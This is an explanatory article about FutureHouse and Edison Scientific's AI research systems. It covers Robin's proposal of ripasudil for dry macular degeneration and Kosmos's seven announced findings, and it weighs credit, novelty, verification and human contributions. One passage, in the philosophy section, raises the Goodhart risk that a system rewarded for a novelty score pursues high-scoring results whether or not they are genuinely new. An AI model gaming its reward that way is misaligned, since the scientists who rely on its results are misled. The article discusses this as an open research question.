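# Sam Rodriques and the debate over what counts as a scientific discovery made by AI

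## Sam Rodriques, FutureHouse and what a claim of AI discovery asserts

Sam Rodriques is a physicist and bioengineer who runs two linked organisations in San Francisco, the nonprofit FutureHouse and the company Edison Scientific. Both build AI systems meant to do scientific research. On 20 May 2025, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) announced in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* what they called the first discovery made by one of these systems. The system, Robin, had proposed ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. They wrote that people had carried out the laboratory work but that "the intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven".

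Some scientists questioned the claim. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubted that the time had come to take people out of research, according to Tran's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*. After reading the preprint (a paper made public before peer review), Kording searched online to see whether human researchers had already explored the idea. FutureHouse replied that it knew of no earlier proposal, but conceded that the result was not a "move 37", AI researchers' term for a bold leap by a machine, named after a startling move by a Go program. When the paper came out in *Nature* a year later, Rodriques and colleagues updated their announcement but left the "entirely AI-driven" sentence unchanged. The argument continues. In October 2026, Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reported a similar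 dispute over a pattern in viral DNA.

### From physics to Edison Scientific

Rodriques started out in quantum information theory and left, according to Freethink, because physics seemed to have too few unsolved problems. In biology he invented tools, including methods for recording which genes are active in a tissue, and where and when. He completed his PhD at MIT in 2019 in the laboratory of the neuroscientist Ed Boyden, then ran a laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London. MIT's profile *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2025) traces FutureHouse to a frustration he felt while working with Boyden. Rodriques thought that even if the literature already contained everything needed to explain the brain, nobody would know, because nobody has time to read it all.

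He has also written that the biomedical literature is unreliable, both in what it reports and in what it leaves out. Duoto quotes the passage in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*. This is awkward for anyone whose systems get their ideas from that literature, though FutureHouse has built a tool that looks for contradictions between papers.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 persuaded Rodriques that language models could produce scientific insights of their own. Around then he met Andrew White, a computational chemist at the University of Rochester who had early access to GPT-4. The two founded FutureHouse in November 2023. In *FutureHouse Co-Founder and CEO Sam Rodriques Named to the TIME100 AI*, Rodriques (2025) described its mission as automating scientific discovery.

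The founders deliberately set up FutureHouse as a nonprofit. In March 2025 Rodriques told Duoto that he did not want commerce to affect the quality of the technology, and that the aim was not to build productivity tools. He also expected that demand would one day force a for-profit spinout, and it did within eight months. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) wrote that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had shown interest in the agents, and that philanthropic money was the wrong way to pay for billing systems and customer support. Part of FutureHouse's staff moved to Edison Scientific. The two founders said they would run both organizations for the time being, under strict controls on self-dealing and conflicts of interest.

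Edison sells access to the systems whose findings it announces. In *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, Rodriques said that Kosmos, Edison's main product, charged customers $200 for each research objective they set, which he called a promotional price. Edison's discovery announcements therefore also advertise its product. The findings may still be true, but there is good reason to ask who else has examined them.

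### Credit, novelty and verification

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as literature search or code. FutureHouse names most of its agents after birds: Crow and Falcon read papers, Finch analyses data, and Owl checks whether anyone has done a given thing before. The developers call a system of agents an "AI scientist" when it does several stages of research, such as forming hypotheses and analysing data. A run is one complete execution of such a system on one research objective. Robin worked with a "lab in the loop", meaning that people carried out the experiments it proposed and gave it the data.

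To say that such a system has made a discovery is to assert several things at once, and they need separate answers.

Credit concerns which parts of a finding are owed to the AI and which to people. People picked the disease, built the system, decided which of its outputs to test, and ran the experiments. Novelty concerns whether anyone already knew the finding or had proposed the idea behind it. Checking this means searching prior work, the earlier publications that contain the finding or come close to it. Novelty is harder than usual to establish in drug repurposing, which means proposing an existing drug for a disease it does not yet treat. Only the pairing of drug and disease can be new, and a passing remark in an old review article may be enough to show that it isn't. Verification concerns what checks a finding has passed and who made them. A drug that works in vitro, on cells in a dish,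 still has to be tested in animals and patients.

In an invented case, a company tells an agent to find something that stops a mould on stored barley, and gives it no further help. The agent picks an allergy drug. Two outside laboratories grow the mould with and without the drug and find that it works. Then a librarian finds a Polish thesis from 1994 reporting the same effect. The claim does well on credit, because the agent did the thinking, and on verification, because the result is true, but it fails on novelty because of the thesis. If the thesis didn't exist and the laboratories hadn't run their tests, the claim would be a new idea that nobody had tested.

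Verification is much harder in some fields than in others. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that in mathematics and program search, a computer can test a candidate solution at almost no cost, often as soon as it appears. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and answers only part of the question. Rodriques told Hard Fork that AI companies like mathematics for much the same reason, because you can tell whether a proof is right. A success rate from one field is therefore a poor guide to the other.

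### What Rodriques expects of an AI scientist

Rodriques's basic argument is that there is more science to do than there are scientists. He told Hard Fork that research consists of deciding what data to gather, gathering them, and drawing conclusions, and that Kosmos is aimed at the last step. As an example, he said he spent six months at a desk in 2019 trying to draw conclusions from his PhD data set. He distinguishes this work from AI that models nature directly, such as systems that predict protein shapes or design antibodies. FutureHouse tries to model the process of doing science. He told MIT that ordinary language is the right medium for this because people reason and form hypotheses in words.

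MIT Media Lab's *Alum Sam Rodriques named to Time100 AI 2025 List* repeats a comparison he made to TIME, that the user of these systems will be like a professor whose graduate students go away, do some work and come back for guidance, only much faster. The comparison settles less about credit than it seems to, because professors and students share credit by long convention, and a student can be asked to defend the work in public. It is more useful on verification, since a careful professor reads a student's result before publishing it. Rodriques accepts this, and told Hard Fork that Kosmos is right about 80 per cent of the time, which he thought similar to a person given the same task, and that anyone who means to publish should check the results.

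*Samuel Rodriques*, a biography on the website of the Milken Institute, a think tank, credits Kosmos with more than 10,000 novel findings since November 2025. If the 80 per cent figure held for all of them, about 2,000 would be wrong. Rodriques also said that checking work is always much faster than producing it. That is plausible for rereading an analysis, but the reverse is true for a proposed drug, because the system can produce the idea overnight and the check that matters is a clinical trial.

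Rodriques's statements point both ways on whether the AI scientist will replace people or assist them. Edison Scientific describes its mission as giving every researcher access to an AI scientist, and Freethink's *Inside the lab training AI to cure diseases* presents the systems as a way to extend scientists' reach. The same page quotes Rodriques on wanting to build "something that is better than we are at understanding complex science". In the Hard Fork interview he recalled predicting, about a year earlier, that agents would generate most of the scientific community's good hypotheses by 2026 or 2027. He thought at the time that he was overhyping, but by December 2025 he considered 2026 ambitious and 2027 a real possibility. People would still choose and run the experiments, but "assistant" would be a poor description of agents that generated most of the good hypotheses.

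Rodriques is more cautious than the heads of the large AI companies about what holds science back. In March 2025 he told Duoto that AI developers lacked data on how scientists actually work and talk, and that robots sense the world poorly. A person can tilt a tube to the light and see what is in it, which is still hard for a robot with a camera. In December he said that clinical trials were the bottleneck in medicine. He called the idea of curing all diseases within a decade "crazy", because even a drug that halted ageing completely would need five or ten years to show that effect. Making the drug, finding patients and waiting for results would be slow even without a regulator. He thought a huge advance was plausible over thirty years.

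These two answers are about different obstacles, so they don't conflict, but he did become more optimistic about the AI. In 2023 he and White expected to need ten years to build agents capable of even semi-autonomous research. By November 2025 they wrote that the goal felt "immediately within reach".

In mid-2026 Rodriques was saying that AI would "massively accelerate the pace of science". Blekhman quotes and disputes this remark in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, using Amdahl's law, an engineering rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If reading and forming hypotheses take up 5 per cent of a project, making them a hundred times faster still leaves the project taking 0.95 + 0.05/100, or about 95 per cent, of its former time. Grant cycles, ethics approvals, mouse breeding and peer review take up the rest of the project,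 and AI shortens almost none of them.

The arithmetic is right, but it does not quite address what Rodriques had told Hard Fork. He had already agreed that trials are the bottleneck. He claimed that drug companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on trials they have planned badly, given what they could have learned from existing data, and that AI can help them choose better ones. Amdahl's law applies to how long a project takes, not to whether it was worth starting. Blekhman and Rodriques may therefore both be right, since one is discussing speed and the other waste. Testing Rodriques's claim would mean checking whether trials chosen with AI succeed more often, which will take years.

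### Whether an AI can be a discoverer

The announcements describe Robin as having made a discovery. Some philosophers think this is a mistake whether or not the biology holds up. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini argued in 2025 that a finding counts as a discovery only if it expresses the finder's competence in the field and the finder has some insight into that competence. On this view, the farmers who came across China's Terracotta Army while digging a well in 1974 found it but did not discover it, and an AI system is in the same position as long as nobody can tell whether it reached its answer through the relevant features of the problem or through accidents of its training data.

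Duede and Friedman, in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, answer with the case of Jocelyn Bell Burnell. In 1967 she was a second-year PhD student watching the chart recorder of a new radio telescope when she noticed what she called "scruff". She could not explain it but kept collecting data. Others, including her supervisor Antony Hewish, worked out that the source was a new kind of object, a pulsar. Hewish shared a Nobel Prize and she did not, but almost everyone agrees that she discovered the pulsar. If she did, discovery cannot require deep competence. Duede and Friedman propose instead that a discoverer is someone or something whose work reveals a gap in knowledge or bridges a known one.

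Duede and Friedman's main AI example is a problem in which items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. One standard rule puts each item into the first bin with room, and another puts it into the bin where it will leave the least space. A research team had a language model write new rules as computer code, while a second program scored each rule and kept the best for the model to improve. After about a million rounds, the system had produced a rule nobody had considered before, which packs bins tightly while avoiding small, useless leftovers. Duede and Friedman credit the system with the discovery because the team could not have found the rule without it, but they do not conclude that the system is a scientist or should win prizes.

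The weak point is the word "succeeds". Duede and Friedman deny that a Roman child who fell through a hole into Nero's buried palace discovered it, because falling through a hole is not a success at anything. But some skill in the finder seems to be what separates a success from a lucky fall. Bell Burnell had at least a modest competence, since she knew what the rest of the sky looked like on her chart. A defender of Bergamaschi Ganapini could require only that much competence and keep the principle, and we would again have to ask how a given system reached its answer. Duede and Friedman concede more to the objection that a discoverer needs the standing to present a finding to other scientists. They grant that current systems mostly lack this standing, but expect the barrier to look arbitrary before long.

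If discovering means closing a gap, as their account holds, FutureHouse's AI gets no credit as a discoverer if somebody had already closed the gap. The dispute over prior work is therefore also about credit.

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, are concerned more with what a machine would have to aim at to do science alone than with who deserves credit today. Scientists want to understand things and to find results that are new and interesting. A machine can pursue such aims only if someone defines them in terms it can compute, and the definitions should not depend on human psychology. Krenn, a physicist, offers his own work as evidence that philosophy can help. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists understand a phenomenon when they can see the consequences of a theory without exact calculation. That idea led Krenn's group to an algorithm that presents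 its quantum-optics designs as simple graphs, from which physicists could generalise. The group has also had AI design more than a dozen gravitational-wave detectors that are better in theory than existing ones. After half a year of study, the researchers could not explain why the designs work, although they could confirm by calculation that they do.

Surprise shows what a computable aim looks like. One measure, Bayesian surprise, is the distance an observation *d* moves one's beliefs about a set of hypotheses *h*:

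S(*d*) = Σ P(*h*|*d*) log₂ [P(*h*|*d*) / P(*h*)], summed over all *h*

A result that raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50 to 90 per cent scores about 0.53 bits, and one that leaves the probability unchanged scores zero. IBM used this measure to estimate the novelty of computer-generated recipes, and combined it with a pleasantness score to find dishes that chefs rated as both new and good.

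But the score depends on what the system believed beforehand, so an agent that had never come across the Polish thesis would find the barley result very surprising. Krenn and Champion say that current measures of novelty capture only a small part of what scientists mean by it. Better measures would still face Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people or machines start aiming at it. A system rewarded for its novelty score has an incentive to find results that score well, whether or not a specialist would call them new. Krenn and Champion raise this danger when they discuss automating the rules of research, and they leave it as an open question.

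## Robin and ripasudil, a drug candidate for dry macular degeneration

Age-related macular degeneration (AMD) damages the macula, the small central part of the retina that people use to read and recognise faces. In the wet form, new blood vessels grow beneath the retina. In the dry form, which makes up 80 to 90 per cent of cases, a layer of cells behind the retina slowly fails, and the light-sensing cells that depend on it die. Most treatments are for the wet form. In *The Role of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cells in Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, Si, Zheng and Zhao (2023) wrote that no drug could effectively prevent the cell loss, and cited a forecast that 288 million people would have AMD by 2040.

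In dry age-related macular degeneration (AMD), a layer of cells called the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE) fails. Each RPE cell supports about 30 light-sensing cells. Light damages the tips of the light-sensing cells, which shed them every day. RPE cells swallow this debris, a process called phagocytosis, and digest it. RPE cells from people with AMD swallow debris much less well than cells from healthy donors of the same age. Robin proposed finding a drug that makes them swallow more.

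### How Robin arrived at ripasudil

In *Robin*, the preprint behind the announcement, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe how the system works. A person gives Robin the name of a disease. Robin turns it into general questions, and Crow, one of its two literature agents, searches for answers. For dry AMD, the search covered 151 papers, from which Robin proposed ten mechanisms that might drive the disease, each with a laboratory test on cells. A second language model judged the proposals in pairs, and RPE phagocytosis ranked first.

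Crow then reviewed about 400 papers on phagocytosis and on existing treatments, and Robin named 30 drugs. Falcon, the other literature agent, wrote a long report on each, and the judge compared the reports. Thirty drugs make 435 possible pairs, so the judge saw a random 300. The Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of their matches, turned its verdicts into a ranking. It gives each drug *i* a strength *s*ᵢ such that

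P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ)

and picks the strengths that best fit the results. A drug twice as strong as another should win two comparisons in three. The strength measures how good a case the judge saw for a drug, which is not the same as the chance that the drug works.

Researchers took the top five candidates into the laboratory. They treated ARPE-19 cells, a widely used line of human RPE cells, with each drug for an hour and then added beads that glow in the acid compartment where a cell digests what it has swallowed. Three hours later they measured the glow cell by cell. Finch, the data-analysis agent, found that a compound called Y-27632 had increased phagocytosis. Y-27632 blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps to control the cell's internal skeleton. (FutureHouse's announcement gives the number of drugs in this round as ten. That fits the preprint's list of 21 tested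 substances better than five does.)

Robin next suggested RNA sequencing, which shows how active each gene is. Cells treated with Y-27632 had about three times the usual activity of *ABCA1*, the gene for a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of the cell. A related gene, *ABCA4*, was already a target in research on macular degeneration. The finding is only a lead, because the experiment did not test whether the increase helps the cell. Ghareeb and colleagues also left open whether any treatment that speeds up phagocytosis would have the same effect.

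After the first results came in, Robin proposed a second set of drugs. The researchers tested ten, and the best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which Japan has approved for glaucoma. FutureHouse went from the idea of Robin to a submitted paper in two and a half months.

### What people contributed

The announcement called the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". The preprint's own methods contradict the word "entirely".

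People chose the disease and the kind of answer Robin should look for. Their instructions asked for tests on cultured cells, preferably simple and quick ones, and for commercially available compounds that nobody had yet tried against the disease. In the eye, RPE cells swallow the tips of light-sensing cells, and Robin proposed feeding them fluorescently labelled tips in the test. The researchers used the beads instead because they were available.

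The analysis also needed a good deal of human help. In this kind of experiment, the analyst must draw boundaries, called gates, that separate live single cells from debris and clumps. In the prompt for Finch, the researchers named the control sample for setting the gates, recommended a way to draw them, named a software package, suggested the statistical test and asked for asterisks over the significant bars. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledged that Finch relies heavily on prompts written by specialists. For the RNA experiment, a person matched the raw sequences to the human genome before Finch compared the genes.

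The AI judge that ranked Robin's drug proposals relied on human preferences. Specialists compared pairs of proposals, and another language model used their choices to write the judge's instructions. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten proposals were also in the specialists' top ten. When shown the same pair again, the judge made the same choice 88 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for the specialists. This consistency does not show that the judge's choices were correct.

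Ghareeb and colleagues ran these experiments with a version of Robin that could decide which tool to call next. It almost always called them in the same order, so they rewrote it as a fixed sequence of steps, which means that people now write the research plan. The models still came up with the ideas within those steps. Nobody at FutureHouse told Robin to pick phagocytosis, ROCK inhibitors, RNA sequencing or ripasudil. That would be a respectable contribution from a junior scientist, but people supplied the method, the standards of judgment and much of the analytical know-how. *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, nevertheless described the human input as only naming the disease and running the experiments.

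Robin cuts the "cognitive labour" of one discovery cycle from 872–937 human hours to under two, according to an estimate in the *Nature* version quoted in Clinical Laboratory International's *Co-Scientist and Robin AI agents deliver validated leukaemia and eye disease drug* (2026). Most of the time saved is reading time. ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026) reports that Robin went through its 551 papers in about 30 minutes, a task estimated to take a person 540 hours. A specialist who already knew the field would not start by reading 551 papers, so the saving is largest for someone new to the disease.

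### Earlier work on ROCK inhibitors

FutureHouse claimed only that Robin was the first to propose using ROCK inhibitors in dry AMD for their effect on phagocytosis. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledged that others had already suggested the drugs for wet AMD and for other eye diseases in which unwanted blood vessels grow.

Both parts of that idea had already been published. Si and colleagues noted that researchers had proposed treating AMD by targeting phagocytosis. Mao and Finnemann (2021), in *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity*, had shown that ROCK inhibitors can restart phagocytosis in RPE cells that have lost it. They worked with rats that lack MerTK, a receptor RPE cells need to swallow debris. The rats' cells can hold on to debris but rarely form the cup of membrane that engulfs it. Y-27632, which later became Robin's first hit, raised the share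 of debris with a cup beneath it from 9 to 80 per cent, and the cells took in 2.6 times as much. Mao and Finnemann suggested eye drops containing a ROCK inhibitor for inherited blindness caused by a faulty MerTK gene, not for AMD.

Other papers come close to anticipating the proposal. Zandi, Nakao and colleagues (2015), in *ROCK-isoform-specific polarization of macrophages associated with age-related macular degeneration*, linked ROCK to AMD through immune cells. Schreiter, Vafia and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Retinal Pigment Epithelium-Based Screening Platform*, had already built a system for finding compounds that increase phagocytosis in human RPE cells. The closest may be *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells by targeting the miR-136-5p/ROCK/NLRP3 pathway* (2020), which tested ripasudil itself on RPE cells and gave AMD as one reason why inflammation in those cells matters.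 That paper concerned inflammation, not phagocytosis, so it doesn't contradict FutureHouse's narrow claim, but it seems to weaken the broader claim in both abstracts that nobody had ever proposed ripasudil for dry AMD.

Ghareeb and colleagues traced Robin's first hit to a single paper in its literature search, which reported that Y-27632 helped human donor RPE cells that were poor at phagocytosis. They cite a review by Si and colleagues for this, but the review's main text mentions neither Y-27632 nor ROCK. This is probably a numbering error, but it affects the sentence a reader would use to judge how far Robin's suggestion went beyond published work.

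Kording, the neuroscientist who searched for earlier versions of the idea, said the value of the work "rises and falls" with this question. He told Tran he thought FutureHouse freely admitted that any specialist would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse's team did not quite admit this, and replied that the hypothesis would have been very hard to reach without the agents. Ali Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist, added that wet and dry AMD begin with similar changes in RPE cells but have different genetic risks and diverge as they advance, so a proposal for one does not carry over to the other.

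Both sides could be right, because specialists may find an idea sensible as soon as they hear it even if none of them has ever proposed it. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask a group of retina researchers for drugs that boost phagocytosis, without mentioning Robin, and count how many named a ROCK inhibitor. FutureHouse compared its judge with specialists on ranking Robin's ideas, which doesn't show whether the specialists could have come up with those ideas themselves.

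Andrew White, FutureHouse's co-founder, told Tran that people on Twitter were calling the idea "obvious in retrospect", "which is great", because it meant they believed it. He said it would help patients in the end, however obvious it was. His reply defended the idea's usefulness, but the critics had questioned its novelty, and it is still unknown whether ripasudil will help patients. FutureHouse's concession that ripasudil was no "move 37" was more relevant to their criticism. That Go move looked like a mistake to expert commentators before it turned out to be strong, whereas nobody thought ripasudil looked like a mistake.

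By the time of the *Nature* paper, Ghareeb and colleagues were describing Robin's strength as "combinatorial synthesis", which ITIF explains as finding non-obvious links between distant parts of the literature. In a *Nature* commentary summarised by Clinical Laboratory International, Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine agreed that the hypotheses largely recombine known facts, and left open whether such systems can do more. Plenty of good human science also recombines known facts, but a recombination is new only if nobody has made it before, and Robin is not a reliable judge of that. Robin was instructed to propose drugs new to the disease, yet when Ghareeb and colleagues had it draw up lists for ten other diseases, it ranked ripasudil third for glaucoma, for which Japan had already approved the drug.

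Silvia Finnemann, one of the people best placed to know of an earlier proposal, is an author of the *Nature* version, which claims there was none. Her authorship is some evidence for that claim, although a co-author is not an independent judge.

### Checks on the result

The preprint reports that ripasudil raised phagocytosis to 7.5 times the level in untreated cells by Finch's analysis, but to only 1.75 times by a person's analysis of the same data. Ghareeb and colleagues put the human figure in brackets and did not explain why the two differed. They described only one difference between the methods, a correction for background glow, which had proved minimal.

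In the *Nature* version, the gap between the AI and human figures has almost closed. Clinical Laboratory International quotes a 1.89-fold increase, and *Put the Lab in the Loop* compares this with an unchanged human figure of 1.75. Neither explains the change. The smaller number is easier to believe, and two analyses now support it, but the episode shows how much depended on a person redoing the analysis. Finch's test scores also suggest that its work needs human checking. ITIF reports that it scored 47.9 per cent on biostatistics tasks and 15.3 per cent on bioinformatics tasks, which need more steps of reasoning. Robin can run Finch ten times and look for a consensus, which removes random errors but not a mistake that all ten runs share.

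The correction also weakens the case that Robin improved its answer between rounds. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports a nearly twofold increase for Y-27632 in the first round, about the same as for ripasudil in the second. Ripasudil beat Y-27632 in the second round, but the preprint lists ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20. Ghareeb and colleagues said a definitive comparison would need other doses and longer exposure.

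The bead test also may not reflect what happens in the eye. It used *E. coli* beads, whereas RPE cells in the eye swallow debris that they recognise through particular receptors. The cells must also digest what they swallow. When they fail to, the residue builds up as lipofuscin, which is toxic to them. A drug that makes ageing cells swallow more without helping them digest it could conceivably make things worse. The rise in *ABCA1* is encouraging because the pump clears fats, but this evidence is indirect. Si and colleagues preferred to target autophagy, the process by which a cell breaks down its own damaged parts, rather than phagocytosis. They thought targeting autophagy would be safer for healthy cells, more efficient at clearing waste and less likely to cause inflammation.

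One of two additions in the *Nature* version is a validation in primary human RPE stem cells, which Ghareeb (2026) reports in *Robin*, a post on Edison Scientific's website. Primary cells come directly from human tissue and tend to behave more like cells in the body than a cell line that laboratories have grown for decades. Although this test was also done in a dish, it is better than the first one.

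The second addition is KL001, an experimental compound that acts on the cell's daily clock. Targeting the clock makes biological sense because RPE cells do most of their swallowing at one time of day. Ghareeb wrote that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had proposed this mechanism before, and that KL001 had never been used in humans or proposed for AMD. KL001 was already on the preprint's list of tested substances in May 2025, but the text did not discuss it. It has a stronger claim to novelty than ripasudil but is less likely to be useful soon, because it lacks the safety record in human eyes that gave ripasudil much of its appeal.

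FutureHouse has not reported testing either compound in animals or patients, and its May 2026 update mentions no such tests. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the journal's press release, says the treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. Early tests could check whether enough of the drug reaches the RPE, since glaucoma drops act at the front of the eye and the RPE lies at the back.

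### What changed between the preprint and *Nature*

Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it’s happening)* (2026) reproduces the *Nature* paper's abstract, which follows the preprint's almost sentence by sentence, so the changes are easy to see.

| Subject | Preprint, May 2025 | *Nature*, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What Robin automates | "the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" | "both hypothesis generation and data analysis for experimental biology" |
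| What it found | "a novel treatment" | "promising therapeutic candidates" |
| What the tests showed | "identified and validated" ripasudil | "confirmed in vitro efficacy" for ripasudil and KL001 |
| What Robin planned | "experimental plans" | "experimental directions" |
| *ABCA1* | "a critical lipid efflux pump" | "a lipid efflux pump" |
| Ripasudil for dry AMD | "never previously been proposed" | unchanged |
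| Robin's place in history | first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a candidate | unchanged, but now "candidates" |

Nearly every change makes the claim match the evidence better. "Novel treatment" was wrong because no patient with dry AMD had taken the drug as part of the work. "Directions" is fairer than "plans" because Robin did not write protocols a laboratory could follow, and the researchers replaced its test material.

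Peer reviewers seem to have been stricter about the medical claims than about the claims for the AI. The strong claims that remain are about priority and autonomy. The *Nature* abstract still credits Robin with all the data analyses in the main text, although a person did the first stage of the RNA analysis, according to the preprint's methods. It also still describes Robin as "autonomously" discovering and validating drugs, a few sentences after calling the approach "semi-autonomous".

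*Nature* took a more cautious view. It published the paper on the same day as one on Google's Co-Scientist, a similar system, and ran an accompanying editorial titled *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*. In its press release, *Nature* describes both systems as assistants that are not meant to replace researchers, and says both teams emphasise that a scientist would always be in the loop. That is hard to reconcile with FutureHouse's claim, still on its website, that the intellectual framework was "entirely AI-driven".

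## Kosmos and its seven announced discoveries

In November 2025, half a year after Robin, Edison Scientific released a second AI scientist, Kosmos. It analyzes existing data without new lab experiments along the way, so its discoveries are patterns in those data and explanations for them. Edison announced seven at once, on topics ranging from solar cells to Alzheimer's disease.

### How a run works

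A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, such as explaining why one group of neurons is especially vulnerable to ageing. According to the system's technical report, *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025), it then works in cycles for up to 12 hours. In each cycle it runs up to ten tasks at once, some for an agent that analyses data by writing code and others for an agent that reads papers. Summaries of the results go into a "world model", a structured record that Kosmos uses to choose the next tasks. Once Kosmos determines that the objective is complete, it writes a report of its findings, linking every statement to a paper or to the code behind it.

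The world model, a shared record, is the main advance over Robin. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so earlier systems lost track of their work after a modest number of steps. With the world model, an average Kosmos run can include 166 data analyses and 36 literature searches, which produce about 42,000 lines of code and cover 1,500 papers.

Kosmos still requires a lot of human work before and after a run. It worked best on clean, clearly labelled data, could not fetch public datasets, and could not be redirected during a run. Two runs on the same objective may reach different findings. Rodriques and Hinks (2025) said in *Kosmos*, the announcement on Edison's website, that they often ran it several times for that reason. For three of the seven discoveries, preliminary runs had gone in other directions, depending on how people had prepared the data. The seven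 are therefore a selection, and Edison has not said how many runs produced nothing useful.

### How many of the seven were new

Rodriques and Hinks counted three discoveries that reproduced human findings and four "novel contributions to the scientific literature". The technical report's abstract has the same count, but later in the report Mitchener and colleagues describe two of the four as added support for existing findings, one as a new analytical method, and only one as something human researchers had missed.

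| Finding | Category in the technical report | What people had already done |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling that protects mouse brains mainly alters the chemistry of nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA | Reproduces a human finding | Made the finding but not yet published it |
| Humidity during heating matters most to the efficiency of perovskite solar cells | Reproduces a human finding | Made the finding and published it after the models' training data ended |
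| Connections per neuron follow a log-normal distribution across species | Reproduces a human finding | Published it early enough to be in the training data |
| High blood levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart | Adds support | Reported a correlation in people and a role in mice |
| A DNA variant may protect against type 2 diabetes through the gene *SSR1* | Adds support | Linked *SSR1* to insulin in cells and animals |
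| In Alzheimer's disease, certain proteins around neurons decline faster after a definite point | New analytical method | Used the statistical technique in other fields |
| Flippase genes become less active with age in vulnerable neurons | New discovery | Collected and analysed the data without noticing it |

The first of these is the cleanest test of Kosmos, because the result was unpublished and no model could have read it. Nine of the 15 chemicals that Kosmos ranked highest were also in the human team's top 15, and the sizes of the changes were almost identical. Kosmos also rejected a rival explanation, that the brain was making nucleotides from scratch. The data could not justify that conclusion, because they showed how much of each chemical was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it.

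The original preprint on the neuron finding might have been in the models' training data, so Mitchener and colleagues reran Kosmos with older models and got the same main findings. Kosmos made mistakes on this dataset. It rejected a similarity between species that was plain in its own graph, and its fitting software produced some impossible averages, which the researchers left out when they compared its numbers with the published ones.

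For the diabetes finding, Kosmos invented a score to rank 7,925 DNA variants:

score = *P* × (1 + *C* + *E*)

Here *P* is the probability that the variant itself causes the association with diabetes, *C* counts how many of three kinds of data agree, and *E* gives up to two points for evidence that the variant lies where a regulatory protein binds. One variant scored 6, the maximum. Mitchener and colleagues were encouraged that experiments had confirmed binding 3.3 times as often in the top-scoring fifth of variants as in the bottom fifth. But confirmed binding earns a point in *E*, so the check looks circular. Better support comes from an outside database in which *SSR1* is the only gene in that stretch of DNA with a significant link to diabetes risk.

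The new method came from a study of tau, a protein that builds up in neurons in Alzheimer's disease. Researchers had arranged groups of neurons in order of how much tau they contained. Kosmos fitted the decline in the surrounding proteins with two straight lines instead of one, which met at 0.58 on a scale where cells turn tau-positive at around 0.5. That suggests the proteins fail after tau accumulates. Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but the researchers preferred its account after eight. They wrote new titles and summaries based on that earlier version, and Kosmos produced its final report from those.

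### SOD2 and scarring of the heart

SOD2 protects cells from a harmful form of oxygen. Kosmos found evidence that people with more SOD2 in their blood have less myocardial fibrosis, the scarring that stiffens a failing heart.

The method, Mendelian randomization, treats inheritance as a natural experiment. Chance decides which gene variants a person inherits, so researchers can compare people who carry a variant that raises a protein with people who don't. With a single variant, the estimate is

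effect of protein on heart = variant's effect on heart / variant's effect on protein

This works only if the variant affects the heart solely through that protein. The heart measurement, an MRI reading called T1, was also indirect, because it rises with swelling as well as scarring.

Researchers chose the question, supplied the two public datasets, told Kosmos to use this method and named the software package for each step. They also ran the analysis themselves. SOD2 ranked first in both analyses, with estimated effects of −0.231 (Kosmos) and −0.258 (human). In each, 32 proteins passed the significance threshold, and 31 were the same. This agreement shows that Kosmos can carry out a prescribed analysis competently. It is much weaker evidence about hearts, because a flaw in the data or in the method's assumptions would have distorted both results equally.

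One of the prescribed steps, colocalization, went wrong. It checks whether a single variant drives both the protein level and the heart reading, or whether two neighbouring variants drive one each. The data file had stored many tiny p-values as zero, so Kosmos mistook thousands of variants for the strongest one, and more errors followed when it merged the tables. Kosmos moved on without repairing the step, used the next package for a related analysis called fine-mapping, and reported near-certainty that the variant was shared. The human analysis agreed, so Kosmos was right, but without that analysis a reader would have had good reason to doubt the result.

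Kosmos also proposed a mechanism in which a variant in the *SOD2* gene disrupts a binding site for miR-222, a small regulatory molecule. Mitchener and colleagues found no predicted miR-222 site there in current databases. Earlier work does show that miR-222 binds somewhere in that part of the gene, so the general idea remains plausible, but the specific claim is unsupported.

The SOD2 finding has a weak claim to novelty. Nauffal and colleagues, whose heart data Kosmos analysed, had already reported that SOD2 levels correlate with fibrosis in people. Kosmos added statistical evidence that the relationship is causal. Mitchener and colleagues explain this in the technical report. Rodriques and Hinks mentioned the earlier work in mice but not the human correlation, so someone who read only the announcement would think the finding was newer than it is. Kosmos's most original suggestion was that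 SOD2 in the blood protects the heart through blood pressure and the lining of the vessels, whereas most earlier evidence concerned SOD2 inside cells. Mitchener and colleagues said that laboratory experiments to test the proposed mechanisms were under way.

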